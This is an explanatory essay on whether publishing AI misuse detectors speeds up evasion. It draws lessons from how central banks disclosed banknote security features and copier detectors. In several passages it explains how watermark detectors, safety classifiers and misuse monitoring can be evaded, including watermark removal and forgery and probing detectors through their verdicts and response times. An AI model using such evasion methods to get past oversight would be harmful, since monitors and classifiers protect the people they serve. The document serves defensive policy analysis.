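# Does publishing AI misuse detectors speed up evasion? Lessons from currency counterfeiting

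## What kinds of checks are being compared, and what counts as evasion?

An AI misuse detector checks whether an AI system produced a piece of content, or whether someone is using an AI system for a purpose its provider forbids. A team with a working detector can release it to everyone, share it with a few organisations, or keep it secret. A newspaper checking a leaked video needs access, and so does a teacher with a suspicious essay. But the person who faked the video could use the same tool to test new versions until one passes. The more people have access to a detector, the easier it is to evade. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, call this the detection dilemma.

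Some companies can no longer keep their detectors completely secret. About 190 organisations have signed a European Union code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which commits them to providing some means of detection (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). They still have to decide who gets access and how much the detector reveals.

Central banks face a similar choice when they design a banknote. Shoppers and cashiers need to know what a genuine note looks like, but counterfeiters can use any description of it to learn what to copy.

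### Three levels of banknote feature

The banknote industry sorts security features by who can check them. An industry glossary, Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*, credits the scheme to the European Central Bank.

A public feature (level 1) is one that people learn to check by touch or sight. On current euro notes, the number in the bottom left corner changes from emerald green to deep blue as the holder tilts the note, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Anyone can make this check without equipment, but it has to be quick. In *Banknote design for retailers and public*, a study for the Dutch central bank, De Heij (2010) allows a member of the public six seconds and a cashier less than two.

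Checking a machine-readable feature (level 2) requires a tool or a sensor. For example, a cashier with an ultraviolet lamp can check whether the stars in the flag on a euro note glow yellow. Vending machines, deposit machines and commercial sorting centres check level 2 features automatically. For that to work, central banks have to give technical specifications to companies they don't control. Yves Timmermans of the National Bank of Belgium lists the possibility that those specifications will leak as one of the main risks of letting private firms sort banknotes.

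A covert feature (level 3) is one that only the central bank knows and can check. One commercial example combines a material in the paper or ink with a matching sensor, which central banks fit to their high-speed sorting machines. Its maker's brochure, Giesecke+Devrient's *The M-Feature*, puts the number of central banks using it at more than 70. (The glossary adds a fourth level, forensic examination by central banks and police.)

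The levels classify features by audience, and one feature can serve several audiences. A security thread may be visible against the light and also carry a magnetic code for machines, as Giesecke+Devrient's *Banknotes that promise maximum security* points out. Central banks can also hold a feature in reserve by putting it into a note without yet announcing it. The trade calls such features "sleeping". De Heij gives the example of a note with three advertised public features and two sleeping ones, which the bank would start to advertise if counterfeiters copied the first three heavily.

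### Four checks on AI

The word "watermark" has two meanings in this comparison. On a banknote, it is a public feature that anyone can see by holding the note up to the light. In AI, it is a statistical signal that a provider puts into its model's output. Readers cannot see this signal, but the provider can test for it with a secret key.

*How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, explains the idea with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". The next word might reasonably be "overcast" or "grey", and a model normally picks between them using a random number. The watermarked model it describes uses the key and the few preceding words instead. The text reads the same either way, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage fit the key.

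*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme called Gumbel-max. For each candidate token (a word or part of one), the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with probability p, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. The detector recomputes r for each token in a passage and adds up −ln(1 − r). Each token contributes 1 on average in unmarked text and more in marked text, and the difference becomes clearer in longer passages. There is hardly any signal when the model has little choice of token, as in code or a short factual answer.

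The provider runs a watermark detector, or lets others run it, on content that may have come from its own models. The detector cannot recognise output from another company's model, which would use a different key or no watermark.

A passive detector is a classifier that judges whether content is AI-made without relying on a planted signal. Schools, publishers, journalists and online platforms run passive detectors on material of unknown origin. In text, the clues include phrases that AI models overuse. In video, they may be physical oddities, such as the shifting facial lines and disappearing teeth that Leibowicz and colleagues mention. A passive detector has no key, so everything it relies on is in its trained model.

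The remaining two checks look for prohibited use, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A safety classifier is a model that the company operating an AI service uses to screen prompts or outputs while the service is running. It can block an answer before the user sees it, for example when someone asks for help making a weapon. Misuse monitoring is slower and broader, with the company's staff and software reviewing activity over time and across conversations and accounts. They might suspect fraud if a group of linked accounts produced four hundred nearly identical polite emails to pensioners, even if each email looked harmless on its own. The company usually responds to suspected misuse by closing the account or investigating.

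### Errors, removal and forgery

All four checks make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an innocent item that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items flagged. A false negative is an item that the detector should have flagged but didn't. Whoever runs the detector sets the threshold for flagging, and moving it to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

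Suppose a university runs a Gumbel-max detector on 10,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and 1,000 of them carry the watermark. Unmarked essays score around 200, and a threshold of roughly 247 holds the false positive rate to one in a thousand, the rate Milis and colleagues use in their experiments. The detector then wrongly flags about nine of the 9,000 unmarked essays. Suppose it also misses 50 of the marked essays because their wording was too predictable to hold much signal. Those 50 are false negatives, even though nobody tried to fool the detector.

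Now suppose that 100 students whose essays the detector would have caught rework them to remove the mark, and 80 succeed. This is removal, which makes marked content pass as unmarked. The detector now misses 130 essays, but only 80 of them because of evasion. Finally, one student types up a classmate's handwritten essay and alters the wording until it appears to carry the watermark. This is forgery, which makes content falsely carry the mark. The number of innocent essays flagged rises from nine to ten, and the harm falls on the classmate.

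Real cases are harder to classify. If a person writes an essay and asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to revise it thoroughly, the result may carry Claude's mark. Detecting that mark is not an error, since Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark only as a sign that Claude may have processed the text. A complete rewrite removes the mark, but it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. A student who rewrites a paragraph only because it was dull removes part of the signal, but this does not count as evasion.

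Evasion therefore means deliberately changing content or conduct so that a check passes something it was meant to catch. Evading a passive detector means altering AI-made content until it looks human-made. Evading a safety classifier means getting a prohibited request or answer through, and evading misuse monitoring means continuing the abuse without a reviewer noticing. Counterfeiters evade banknote checks by forgery, which requires adding convincing features to worthless paper. Adaptation is broader and includes any change in attackers' behaviour in response to a check, even if it fails.

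### What a team can publish

"Publishing a detector" can mean at least six different things, and a team can do some without the others.

- It can reveal that the detector exists. The maker of the covert banknote feature advertises it openly and keeps its workings secret.
- It can describe the method in enough detail for a specialist to understand or rebuild it.
- It can report error rates. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends giving the threshold and the expected false positive rate, along with the length of text the detector can handle and its known failures.
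- It can release the code or the trained weights, the numbers that a model has learned. With the weights, anyone can run a passive detector privately. With only a description of the model, they would need their own data and computing power to train a version of it.
- It can release the keys, where there are any. Someone who has a watermark's key can test for the mark and can also work out which words would strengthen it.
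- It can let outsiders query the detector, by submitting an item and receiving an answer, while everything else stays on the team's own computers.

Access to a detector comes in degrees. With verdict-only access, an outsider sees just yes or no. Score access adds a confidence value. Full access exposes the detector's inner workings, which for a text watermark can mean a separate score for every token. A team can also restrict who can query the detector and how often. Anthropic offers watermark detection to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses with legal duties of their own.

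Companies can publish some of these items while keeping others secret, as current text watermarks show. Google has published the method behind its SynthID-Text watermark and working code, and Anthropic uses a version of the same method. But outsiders cannot inspect the settings and keys either company uses in its products, and neither company has published how its detector is calibrated, as Nemecek and colleagues complain.

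Even a team that publishes nothing reveals information when it acts on its results. If a platform removes a video within seconds of its upload, the uploader learns that the video was detectable. Leibowicz and colleagues rank such responses by how much they reveal, from immediate removal down to internal statistics, which give an adversary no signal.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a standard rule in computer security, a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, also interprets the principle more generally to mean that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace. A bank that loses the key to a safe can change the lock, but if the safe is secure only because nobody knows how it works, the bank has to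 buy a new safe once the design becomes known.

Designers can make the assumption this principle requires without publishing, and people who fight fraud often prefer not to publish. The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the country's banknotes, asked suppliers for machine-readable features that even experts would find hard to identify, according to Route Fifty's *BEP seeks machine-readable counterfeit detection* (2021). Leibowicz and colleagues likewise argue that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of obscurity.

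A text watermark fits the principle fairly well, because its method can be public while its key stays secret. A passive detector fits badly, because it has no key to change and its owner would have to retrain it instead. The simple version of the principle also considers only what an opponent knows, but someone who can query a detector may be able to get past it without knowing the method or the key.

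### The question to answer

The question is whether publication makes evasion happen sooner or more often than it otherwise would. Evasion after publication does not by itself show this effect, because the evasion might have happened anyway.

Counterfeiting is usually measured in ppm, the number of counterfeits found per million genuine notes in circulation. Suppose a central bank advertises a new security feature when the rate is 20 ppm, and two years later the rate is 30 ppm. The bank can't tell from these figures what effect the advertising had, because that depends on what the rate would have been without it. If better printers would have pushed the rate to 30 ppm anyway, the advertising made no difference. If the rate would have reached only 22 ppm, the advertising added 8 ppm. If it would have reached 40 ppm, the advertising lowered it by 10 ppm.

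The banknote figures also include only counterfeits that somebody finds, so a campaign that teaches people to check their notes can raise the count even if counterfeiters do nothing new. Publicity for a new note also often comes when the figures are already unusual, since excessive counterfeiting is one of the reasons De Heij lists for issuing one.

Whether publication makes evasion happen sooner is also a separate question from whether it makes evasion more common. Publication might bring forward an attack that was coming anyway without changing how much evasion occurs in the long run. That would still matter to a defender who needed the extra months to prepare a replacement.

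With AI, it is also hard to tell which disclosure people responded to. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, before the public could query a detector. Nemecek and colleagues report that within a week, a tool that claimed to remove the watermark had more than ten thousand stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. No one had published evidence that the tool worked. The stars show interest in evasion after an announcement, but they are weak evidence of successful evasion and no evidence about the effect of releasing a detector.

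A better test compares attackers who have the detector with attackers who do not. Milis and colleagues compare an "uninformed" attacker, who alters text blindly, with an "informed" one, who uses the detector's outputs. The difference between their success rates measures how much access helps. Central banks cannot issue the same note both with and without publicity, so the evidence on counterfeiting has to come from rougher comparisons between notes, countries and periods.

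## How did central banks decide what to tell the public?

Until the 1970s, central banks told the public almost nothing about how to recognise a genuine note. Antti Heinonen, who worked at the Bank of Finland, explains why in an article for CashEssentials, a website about cash. Central banks considered secrecy about a note's features part of its security and expected publicity to help only counterfeiters. They also saw no need to win people's trust by explaining the notes.

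Some issuers printed threats on their money instead. Swedish notes carried a warning that counterfeiters would hang, and North American notes had the words "To counterfeit is death".

Police and banks received descriptions of banknotes. In 1923 a congress in Vienna set up the International Criminal Police Commission, which circulated newsletters about genuine and counterfeit notes. Its first book on the subject, in 1937, covered the currencies of 45 states, colonies and regions. Central banks also sent each other the visual details of new notes and passed those details on to local banks. If a serious counterfeit appeared, the public might hear something, usually that the paper felt different or that the raised printing was missing.

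Everyone had access to the notes, and a counterfeiter could study a watermark for as long as he liked, so the secret the banks kept was their advice about which details to look at.

### From a confidential brochure to every household

The Bank of Finland produced its first brochure on security features in 1981, in a limited edition for bank cashiers. Heinonen was not a cashier and had great difficulty getting a copy, even though he was preparing background material for the country's next series of notes. When the new notes came out in 1986 and 1987, the bank sent every household in Finland a brochure describing the watermark, the security thread and the intaglio printing, which leaves raised ink on the paper.

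The Finns had taken advice from abroad. An official of the Swiss National Bank visited in May 1983 and explained that the Swiss had been giving out leaflets through banks since 1976, one for each new denomination, and running announcements on television. Austria's central bank ran campaigns continuously, not just when it issued a new note, to keep people aware of the security features. Heinonen attended some of its training events in 1984. Other central banks followed from the mid-1980s.

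Heinonen attributes the change to copying machines. Making a passable counterfeit had required skill in plate making and lithography. Photocopiers, and later colour copiers and digital printing, let people without those skills do it. Central banks decided that a wider public needed to know how to tell a genuine note from a copy.

A photocopier reproduces the picture on a note but not the watermark, the thread or the raised ink, so someone who knows to hold a note up to the light can reject a photocopy at once. The same advice helps a person with a copier much less, because the copier cannot add a watermark to the paper. But a gang with its own printing works may be able to use a list of features as a list of things to make. Publicity therefore became more attractive to central banks as amateurs made up more of the likely counterfeiters.

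That argument does not cover every counterfeiter. *Currency Design in the United States and Abroad* (Anderson and Williams, 2007) describes counterfeiters ranging from people with scanners and inkjet printers to foreign governments with intaglio presses. It also cites a 1993 report by the US National Research Council, which concluded that a determined and well-funded counterfeiter could simulate nearly any single feature. The council recommended combining several features with aggressive law enforcement.

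Central banks also combined publicity with technical defenses against copiers. They added foil and silk-screen printing to notes in the 1980s, according to de Heij, and later arranged for copiers and software to include a secret banknote detector.

Heinonen was there for part of this history, and his account is good evidence of what central bankers believed. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because he treats the case for publicity as settled and gives no counterfeiting figures from before and after the change. He also mentions that people had come to expect more openness from central banks, so security was probably not the only motive.

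### Advertising a few features

Many central banks began by describing every feature, in leaflets that sometimes listed more than 20, far more than even an enthusiastic reader could remember. Austria's central bank chose five, one for each finger, and kept to that number until the euro replaced the schilling. The Bank of England has cut its list to two, which work for all its current notes. More than 60 central banks now use a short slogan like the euro area's "Feel – Look – Tilt".

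Publicizing only a few security features also lets a central bank keep others in reserve. Heinonen assumes that counterfeiters will concentrate on the features the campaign highlights. If the bank announces a reserve feature after a surge in counterfeiting, existing fakes should fail the new check, and the bank does not have to replace genuine notes because they already carry the feature.

Holding a feature in reserve works only if counterfeiters have neglected it. A counterfeiter who copies everything visible on the note may already have reproduced it. Heinonen says a bank could use this method but does not name one that has. A bank may also disclose a feature without promoting it. The Bank of England, for example, describes further features on its website under "Check more features". Few shoppers may read that page, but counterfeiters have more reason to.

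Announcing a reserve feature also makes things harder for the public, because the bank has to start teaching people again each time it switches to a new check. Heinonen argues that a message about banknotes must be repeated consistently for years to have an effect, so he wants some continuity in the public features. But advertising the same checks for that long also gives counterfeiters time to work on them.

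### Telling the machine makers

Central banks share more detail about machine-readable features, but with a smaller audience. On euro notes, these features include ultraviolet, infrared and magnetic signals, according to Timmermans. Anderson and Williams give a similar public list for US notes. The types of signal are therefore public, but the exact specification and the methods each manufacturer's machine uses to check it are confidential.

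The euro area had a practical reason to share information, because by 2013 private cash handlers were finding more than 95% of the counterfeit euro notes detected, at large sorting centres or in machines at banks and shops. The European Central Bank (ECB) had adopted rules for these handlers in 2010 that require annual equipment tests, staff training and inspections by national central banks.

According to Timmermans, a counterfeiter could test forgeries without leaked specifications by opening a bank account under a false identity and using a deposit machine. This would be verdict-only access, showing only whether a forgery passed. Timmermans wrote that no one had yet produced counterfeit euros designed to get past private machines, but he did not rule it out.

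Timmermans expects that a software fix for a successful forgery could take weeks or months to reach every machine, and in the meantime central banks might have to stop the affected machines from recycling notes. When the ECB issued a new €5 note in May 2013, operators needed several months to adapt all their machines.

### Keeping some features for the issuer

Covert features let central banks check notes a second time after private machines have accepted them. They also help reveal when those machines are failing, because if a forgery started to pass the machines, more of the counterfeits would reach the central bank undetected. Timmermans therefore lists a rise in the share of counterfeits found by central banks as an early warning sign.

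In 2021, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing sought new covert features for its currency. Mitchell's *New Features Sought for US Currency* reports that the Bureau wanted a feature that experts would struggle to identify and that would be difficult to explain. Only a sensitive, stand-alone detection system should be able to read it, and it had to resist simulation or duplication. The Bureau would consider laboratory prototypes and other demonstrated technologies, but not anything already on sale.

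The last condition makes sense if secrecy is part of the protection, because a product already on the market has other customers and its maker may have published a brochure about it. But the Bureau made its request publicly, so counterfeiters could learn that it wanted a new covert feature. It evidently considered that acceptable.

De Heij is more doubtful about how much central banks can keep secret. He points out that patent applications are public and may reveal the basic principle of a feature, and that the internet makes information harder to contain once it is out. He recommends that central banks release controlled information themselves instead of fighting a "rearguard action". In his view, a note's security comes mainly from how its features fit together, so describing one reveals less than it seems to. Even so, he withholds details in his own study, especially about machine-readable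 features.

### Do people use the information?

Awareness campaigns have had limited success. Anderson and Williams report studies in which many people could not name a single security feature of their own currency. By 2010 the Dutch generally knew two, the watermark and the holographic stripe, but de Heij found them unwilling to check notes in daily life.

People may know that a security feature exists without knowing enough to check it. Mitchell reports in *Banknote Security* that in a survey by the Dutch central bank, 75% of people knew that the banknote paper had a watermark, but only 5% knew what it depicted. Most of them could have noticed a missing watermark, but not one with the wrong picture.

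Counterfeiters do not always need to imitate the advertised features. Germany's Bundesbank reported a marked increase in August 2020 in counterfeits that did not try to imitate any security feature. Heinonen also mentions that film-prop money was widely used as counterfeit cash. The makers of these notes relied on people not looking, so they gained nothing from official descriptions of watermarks and holograms.

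People can spot counterfeits much better when someone asks them to look. In *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (2016), van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues tested 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in Germany and the Netherlands. Each person sorted 200 euro notes, in five stacks of 40, into genuine and counterfeit. Twenty of the notes were counterfeits that had been in circulation, which the researchers considered fairly deceptive. Participants knew that every stack contained at least one counterfeit.

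| Group | Counterfeits detected | Genuine notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 79% (15.8 of 20) | 8.3% (14.9 of 180) |
| Cashiers | 88% (17.6 of 20) | 4.8% (8.6 of 180) |

Consumers took an average of 6.3 seconds per note, close to the six seconds de Heij allows. They reported checking 2.43 features on average, and those who reported checking more found more counterfeits. This fits the case for telling the public about several features but doesn't prove it, because people who check more features may simply be more careful.

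The 79% also measures what people can do when they are looking for counterfeits. Only 14% of the consumers had checked a note in the previous six months, and some participants who said they had checked one had only used a machine. The sample may also have been better at spotting counterfeits than the general population. It contained more men and more highly educated people, and the researchers recruited most of the German consumers at Bundesbank events, where visitors may be more interested in banknotes than most people.

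False alarms help explain why people rarely check. Suppose 20 notes in every million are counterfeit. Consumers who performed as they did in the experiment would find about 16 of the 20, but they would also reject about 83,000 genuine notes. Cashiers would find 17 or 18 and reject about 48,000 genuine notes. A shop could not operate with that many false alarms, even if each led only to a short argument at the till.

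In practice people would probably reject far fewer notes, because they become less suspicious when counterfeits are rare. Van der Horst and colleagues compare their results with a 2006 Dutch study in which one third of the notes were counterfeit. Consumers in that study detected 92% of the counterfeits and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine notes. Half of them had received training and all had more time, so the proportion of counterfeits does not explain the whole difference between the two studies. But if people flag fewer genuine notes when counterfeits are rare, they are likely to miss more counterfeits too.

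The German and Dutch experiment mainly tested whether clean notes make counterfeits easier to find. Half of the note sets were clean and half were dirtier. With a clean set, cashiers found almost one more counterfeit out of 20, after the researchers allowed for differences between participants. But false alarms also rose, by 1.5 percentage points on average across all participants. People had become more suspicious without getting better at telling counterfeits from genuine notes.

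A publicity campaign could also make people nervous without teaching them anything. Counting only the counterfeits that people catch would not distinguish between these effects. The experiment cannot show whether official campaigns make people nervous or teach them something, because it had no comparison group that had never received the information.

Some of the cues people use, such as how new a note looks, do not come from campaigns. Participants wrongly flagged 14.7% of genuine notes that looked brand new, more than twice the overall rate of 6.5%. A later Dutch central bank paper, *Banknote verification relies on vision, feel and a single second*, tested how well people judge real and counterfeit notes by sight and touch in limited time. As the title indicates, a second can be enough. That leaves little time to check a list of features, so people may be relying on a general familiarity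 with money that they gain without central bank guidance.

Publicity may still be worthwhile if it reaches retailers. A Dutch retailer receives about 120 notes a day, while a member of the public receives only one or two. Counterfeiters also usually want to spend a fake in a shop and get genuine change. De Heij therefore argues that central banks should focus more on retailers, as the Bank of Canada does. However, Heinonen notes that the cashier in a kiosk or filling station may be a temporary employee whose employer has little reason to pay for training.

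The detection figures also leave out some of the benefit of public checks. When a cashier hands back a suspicious note, the customer may leave with it and nobody records a counterfeit. The 95% share found by private cash handlers therefore does not show that these checks are useless.

### What central banks publish about counterfeits

Central banks also have to decide what to say about the counterfeits they find. Publishing pictures of a fake's mistakes helps cashiers recognise similar fakes, but it also shows counterfeiters what to correct. Totals alone reveal much less, but many central banks do not publish those either.

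*Information on banknote counterfeiting published by central banks and issuing authorities* (Amago, Ereña and Hernández, 2024), a study from Spain's central bank, surveyed the websites and annual reports of issuers around the world. It found recent national figures for 38.8% of countries, with shares of 83.3% in Europe, 31.6% in the Americas and 18.5% in Africa. These percentages partly reflect the choice to count countries rather than central banks. Six Caribbean states, for example, count as six non-publishers although one bank issues their currency.

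In the euro area, 16 of the 20 national central banks published counterfeit figures, and those of France, Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg did not. The ECB publishes figures for the euro as a whole, so the public can still see the scale of the problem for the currency, though not how many counterfeits turn up in each of those four countries.

The published figures often lack detail. Six of the 16 euro area banks gave totals without a breakdown by denomination, and only three included counterfeits of other currencies. Information about how criminals made the counterfeits is even rarer, though the Swiss federal police publish the printing method. Austria's central bank used to show images and videos of counterfeit security features, but the page no longer exists. Türkiye's central bank shows images and lets people search for known counterfeits by serial number, but Amago and colleagues found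 no totals there.

Some authorities have become less open over time. The central bank of Barbados published less and less about counterfeiting, and by 2023 it did not mention it at all. The US Federal Reserve's annual reports contain no counterfeiting data, while those of the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, include a very brief overview.

Amago and colleagues note that counterfeiting figures may be missing because a central bank does not want to disclose them, or because the police or another body is responsible for reporting them. Either way, the gaps make it harder for outsiders to compare counterfeiting rates before and after a central bank publishes a feature.

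### Disclosure in the newest redesigns

Currency authorities disagree in their latest redesigns about whether a note's artwork needs protection. The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing normally releases a design only six to eight months before issue, according to its *Currency Redesign* page, which gives the public and cash handlers time to learn about the note. The Bureau argues that an earlier release would help counterfeiters and confuse people, and it withholds preliminary concepts for the same reasons. It gives samples to machine manufacturers before full production because more than 10 million machines worldwide handle US currency. Its schedule begins with a new $10 note in 2026 and ends with the $100 in 2034.

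There is a good argument for not publishing a new note's details until it is in circulation. Before then, shoppers have nothing to check, but counterfeiters can use the details to start work. Someone might even pass off an imitation before most people have seen a genuine note.

The ECB (2026) has shown its artwork much earlier. In July 2026 it published ten possible designs for the next euro notes and invited the public to comment. It expects to choose one around the end of the year, and the notes will not circulate until later years. It has promised new and improved security features but has not described them.

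The ECB can show its designs early because it chooses the picture separately from most of the security features. Designers had to suggest images that could later become security features, and the jury scored the placement of those images. But the *Report of the Design Contest Jury on the winning design proposals* explains that the ECB will decide on the actual foil stripes, watermarks and colour-changing elements later. Counterfeiters therefore get an early look at a picture, which they could easily copy anyway once the note was issued.

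The contest still involved a good deal of secrecy. Jury members signed confidentiality agreements and judged the entries at the ECB in Frankfurt, using material the bank supplied. Designers could not announce that they were taking part. Some of these rules were meant to keep the judging impartial, so not all of them reflect a fear of counterfeiting.

The Bank of England also consulted the public years before issuing its next series of notes. Nearly 500,000 people responded to its consultation on which animals to feature, and it chose the puffin, barn owl, bumblebee and hedgehog. In *Celebrating the UK's wildlife on our banknotes*, the Bank says that it selected wildlife partly because animals offer recognisable shapes and movements for security features. It has also published minutes of a March 2026 meeting where its staff told wildlife experts that security features work best as part of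 an easily recognisable image. The meeting also included a briefing on confidentiality. Counterfeiters therefore know which animals will appear, but not how the images will change when someone tilts the note.

On 3 September 2026 the Bank of Canada (2026) unveiled a vertical $20 note with a portrait of King Charles III. The same day, it published close-up pictures and videos of the note's public security features on a web page titled *Canada's new vertical $20 bank note*. The features include a transparent-looking "bubble" with magnified 20s inside it and a maple leaf that changes colour.

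## What happened when central banks kept a detector secret inside copiers and software?

Central banks also try to stop people copying banknotes. Over the past three decades, manufacturers have built banknote detectors into colour copiers, scanners, printers and image-editing software. When a detector recognises a banknote, the machine will not copy it or the program will not open the image.

Central banks kept secret how the detectors worked, and at first they did not tell the public that software contained one. This secrecy was hard to maintain because the detector ran on equipment the counterfeiter owned.

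### The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group

In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners. It later grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, according to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. According to its website, the G10 governors authorised a group of central banks in May 2000 to develop a system to deter people from counterfeiting money on personal computers. The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System.

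The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group had 27 member banks in 2004. Its *About CBCDG* now lists 36, including the ECB and the central banks of the United States, Britain and Japan, but not those of China or India.

Digimarc, an American digital watermarking company, developed the software. A digital watermark here is a signal hidden in an image for a machine to read, and central banks embed it in the note's artwork.

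The work began before the governors' announcement. In November 1999 Digimarc was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its important contracts. With its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (1999), it filed a contract for a "counterfeit deterrence system", blacking out the client's name but leaving in a reference to detecting and deterring banknote counterfeiting. In a 2008 filing, Digimarc named the client as the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks. Anyone who read the 1999 filing could therefore have learned of the project years before most users of the software did.

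Central banks gave manufacturers the finished code for free, but only in a form that computers could run and people could not easily read. According to Murdoch and Laurie (2004), in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, even the companies that built the code into their products did not learn how it worked. Those products included Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer software and Canon's scanner software.

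Adobe first included the code in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, and the central banks had asked it not to publicise this. By January 2004 the press was reporting that Photoshop would not open pictures of money, and Adobe confirmed it. A company spokesman said Adobe was not the first software firm to use the code, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*. The G10 governors publicly noted the group's progress that March.

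Adobe could hardly have kept the secret for long, because its software shows blocked users an error message with a link to the group's website. Any designer putting a banknote in an advertisement could discover the system by accident.

### What the group discloses

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group now openly describes the system's purpose. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the system one layer of protection among several and says manufacturers adopt it voluntarily. It also says that the system cannot track what people do with their computers, and that independent testers have confirmed it does not affect privacy.

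The group does not explain how the software recognises a note. Its questions and answers contain no error rates, no list of products and no name for the independent testers. In 2004 a spokeswoman for the US Federal Reserve declined to say how many companies used the code, citing confidentiality agreements.

Some of this secrecy has little to do with keeping counterfeiters from learning the method. A counterfeiter who saw the detector's error rate would learn that it sometimes misses notes, but not which ones. Photographers would learn how often to expect a false alarm, and outsiders could better judge whether the system was worth having. A list of products that contain the detector is more sensitive, because a counterfeiter could use it to choose a product without one.

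The promise not to track users also limits what the central banks can learn. If the software reports nothing back, nobody can count the people it has stopped. The group could count visits to its website from the error message, but those visitors would include curious people and frustrated designers.

### Kuhn and the copier pattern

Outsiders had already identified an older detector in colour copiers. In early 2002, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, was experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not reproduce banknotes. Euro notes had entered circulation that January.

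*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a single page dated 8 February, explained that modern colour copiers search for a pattern of five circles, each a millimetre across. The circles are usually yellow but sometimes green or orange. Kuhn named the pattern after the constellation Orion and EUR, the currency code for the euro.

Designers hide the circles in the banknote's artwork. On an older British £20 note with a portrait of the composer Edward Elgar, the circles were the heads of musical notes. On some American bills, they are the zeros in small yellow numbers scattered across the background.

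Omron, a Japanese electronics company, had filed a patent application in 1994 that appears to describe the pattern and how to detect it, so the pattern was not a complete secret before Kuhn's page. But the application was no use to people who didn't know it existed, and Kuhn's page showed people what to look for on their banknotes.

The pattern has no secret key, so anyone who knows it can print it. The circles alone stopped the copier that researchers tested, whatever else was on the page. In December 2025, a settlement administrator in the United States posted cheques to people affected by a data breach at a health insurer. The cheques carried several copies of the pattern, presumably so that copiers would reject them. This was harmless, but it resembled forgery in that the cheques carried a mark that copiers use to detect banknotes.

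Central banks kept using the pattern long after Kuhn identified it. It appears on the second series of euro notes, which the ECB began issuing in 2013, on Swedish notes from 2015, and on Swiss and Australian notes from 2016. The banks evidently still saw some value in it, though the value need not have been large, since printing a few more circles costs very little.

### Murdoch and the software

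Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, concluded in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) that Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro used a method other than looking for Kuhn's circles, and probably ignored the circles altogether. When the news about Photoshop broke, people had assumed that it looked for them. Murdoch tested this assumption by automatically generating many images and submitting them to the software. Some images that contained the circles opened normally, while both programs blocked others that contained none.

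A June 2004 article in the *Observer*, a British newspaper, still repeated the mistaken explanation that the software detected the five circles. A counterfeiter who relied on the press would have studied the wrong feature.

Murdoch learned a lot about the detector from its yes-or-no answers. He found borderline images where adding a single column of pixels changed the result. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro gave the same results on these images, which suggested that both ran the same code. He found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock market symbol, in that code. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the code for the central banks.

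Murdoch also noticed that the software handled ordinary banknotes and photographs quickly but spent several extra seconds on borderline images. He suggested that the detector ran a series of tests and kept a running score. A high enough score would block the image, a low enough score would let it through, and anything in between would go on to a slower test. This was an inference, but it shows that a system that gives only a verdict can reveal more through how long it takes.

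The detector could identify a banknote from a small part of its image. Murdoch scanned an English £20 note at 3,524 by 1,906 pixels and found that the software could recognise a piece measuring 319 by 319 pixels, about 1.5% of the image. Some parts of the note produced much stronger detections than others.

Murdoch and Ben Laurie, a software developer, then examined the code while it was running. They described several stages of the calculation at a hackers' conference in Berlin in December 2004, but they did not recover the whole design. *Software detection of banknote images*, a poster from 18 months later, still describes the method as "not publicly known" (Murdoch, 2006).

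People could evade the detector without knowing its whole design. Murdoch reported that some minor changes to an image could prevent the software from recognising a note. He also expected that disabling the detector inside the program would be easier than understanding it.

The central banks had kept the source code to themselves but sent a working copy of the detector to every customer. Someone who tests forged notes in a bank's deposit machine risks losing the notes and being caught, but Murdoch could test as many images as he liked on his own computer without the central banks noticing. People could test a downloadable AI detector just as freely, and its developer would have no way of noticing.

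### Why the detector preferred to miss banknotes

Murdoch tried to make the software block an image that was not a banknote but never succeeded. Adobe said publicly that it had rejected earlier versions offered by the central banks because they produced too many false positives, which helps explain why he failed.

Adobe had good reason to be strict about false positives. Suppose people open ten million images in Photoshop every day, including ten they intend to use for counterfeiting. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would block about 100 innocent images a day. Even if it also caught all ten counterfeiters, more than 90% of the blocked images would be innocent. Each false positive could make a paying customer lose some work, with no obvious way to appeal.

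A false alarm hurt Adobe and its customers, while a missed banknote hurt whoever later accepted the counterfeit. Adobe was free to refuse the code, so the central banks had to settle for a detector that Adobe could tolerate.

A perfect detector would still have annoyed some people, because the software cannot distinguish legal copying of banknotes from counterfeiting. Many countries allow pictures of money in advertisements or textbooks, subject to rules about size and use.

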